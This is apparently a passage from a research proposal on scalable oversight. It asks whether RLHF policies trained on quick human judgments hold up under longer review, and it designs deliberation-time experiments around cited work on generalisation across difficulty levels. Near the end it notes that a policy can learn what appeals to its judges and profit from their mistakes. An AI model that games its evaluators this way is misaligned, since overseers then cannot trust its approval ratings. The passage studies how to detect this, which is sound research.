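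Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ran a test of this kind with the same layout as the invented table. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, and divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. The benefit shrank as the gap between the training and test levels grew, and with a large enough gap, models sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, training on the easiest level helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half.

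If generalisation across deliberation times works like generalisation across difficulty levels, a policy trained on one-minute judgments might do well after ten minutes' review and badly after an hour's. The ten-minute condition is meant to detect this pattern. Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies may have been too optimistic because they divided questions into only two or three difficulty levels.

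Those earlier studies disagree. In a 2024 study by Hase and others, cited by Kordi and colleagues, training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Another, by Sun and others, found that reward models carried over from easy to hard tasks more reliably than models trained directly on example answers. The training method may explain part of the conflict. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved performance on harder ones with every method it tried except plain supervised fine-tuning. A reinforcement-learning method generalised best, though accuracy still fell as the problems grew more complex. These results are mildly encouraging for RLHF, which also uses reinforcement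 learning, but the problems had correct answers to learn from.

The time a person needs may also be a poor measure of difficulty for a model. In Kordi and colleagues' data, the number of reasoning steps in a problem correlated with its difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of maths problems and −0.08 in another. For a model, an answer that takes a person an hour to check may be no further from the training data than one that takes a minute.

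### What else changes when judges get an hour

A judge who gives a verdict after one minute and then deliberates for another 59 may stick to the first impression, as people did in Bago and colleagues' experiment with headlines. A new judge has no first impression to defend, but may reject the answer simply because their standards differ from the first judge's. Researchers could use both arrangements, assigned at random. When a new judge gives the slow verdict, a new judge should also give the repeated one-minute verdict, so that ordinary disagreement between judges affects both comparisons equally.

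Judges may also stop early. If most finish in 12 minutes, the hour-long condition measures little more than the ten-minute one. Paying by the hour and asking for notes on what they checked would help, but a locked "submit" button might only make them wait. The main analysis should compare judges by the time they were allowed, whether or not they used it all, because excluding those who stopped early would leave only the most diligent in the hour-long group. Existing data can't easily replace such an experiment. Reviewers of academic papers, for example, don't say whether they spent ten minutes or two hours on a review, as Evans and colleagues point out.

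Judges given an hour also have time for research. If they can search the web and the ten-minute judges can't, the experiment can't separate the effect of longer thinking from the effect of new facts. In both groups, half the judges could have web access and the other half only the documents supplied. Researchers also need a rule about chatbots, since judges with an hour could ask one for a verdict, and it might make the same mistakes as the policy.

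Fatigue could affect short and long judgments differently. Someone making one-minute judgments may see hundreds of answers in a day, while an hour-long judge sees only six or seven. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress and strain during rating may shift what people prefer. If a whole team works under the same conditions, its members may shift in the same direction, so checks on whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem. This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no measurements of raters. Showing raters some of the same answers early and late in a session would be an inexpensive test. AISI's agenda mentions another attention problem, that people looking for rare failures see almost nothing but acceptable work. This could make hour-long judges careless if the policies are good.

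Judges should have the same expertise at every deliberation length, so one pool of judges should be randomly assigned across the lengths. If the expensive hour-long reviews went only to specialists, a difference in results could come from expertise rather than time. Recchia and colleagues found that 20 minutes of research did little to help non-specialists spot GPT-4's mistakes. Repeating the test with specialists would show whether an hour is more useful to people who know what to check.

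Judges who have an hour can still be wrong, and their mistakes favour the policy trained on hour-long judgments, because it has learned what appeals to such judges. Its 60% approval might partly reflect those mistakes, which would make the gain from slow training look too large and the share recovered by fast training look too small. To check this, researchers could include some requests with known answers and compare how often judges accept wrong answers from each policy at each deliberation time.

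For the other requests, some reviews should last longer than any used in training. Specialists could spend a full working day reviewing each of 50 answers that judges had approved after an hour, which would take about 400 hours in total. If all 50 passed, probably fewer than 6% of all such approvals would fail a day's review. If ten failed, an hour would be too short to serve as the standard for slow judgment.
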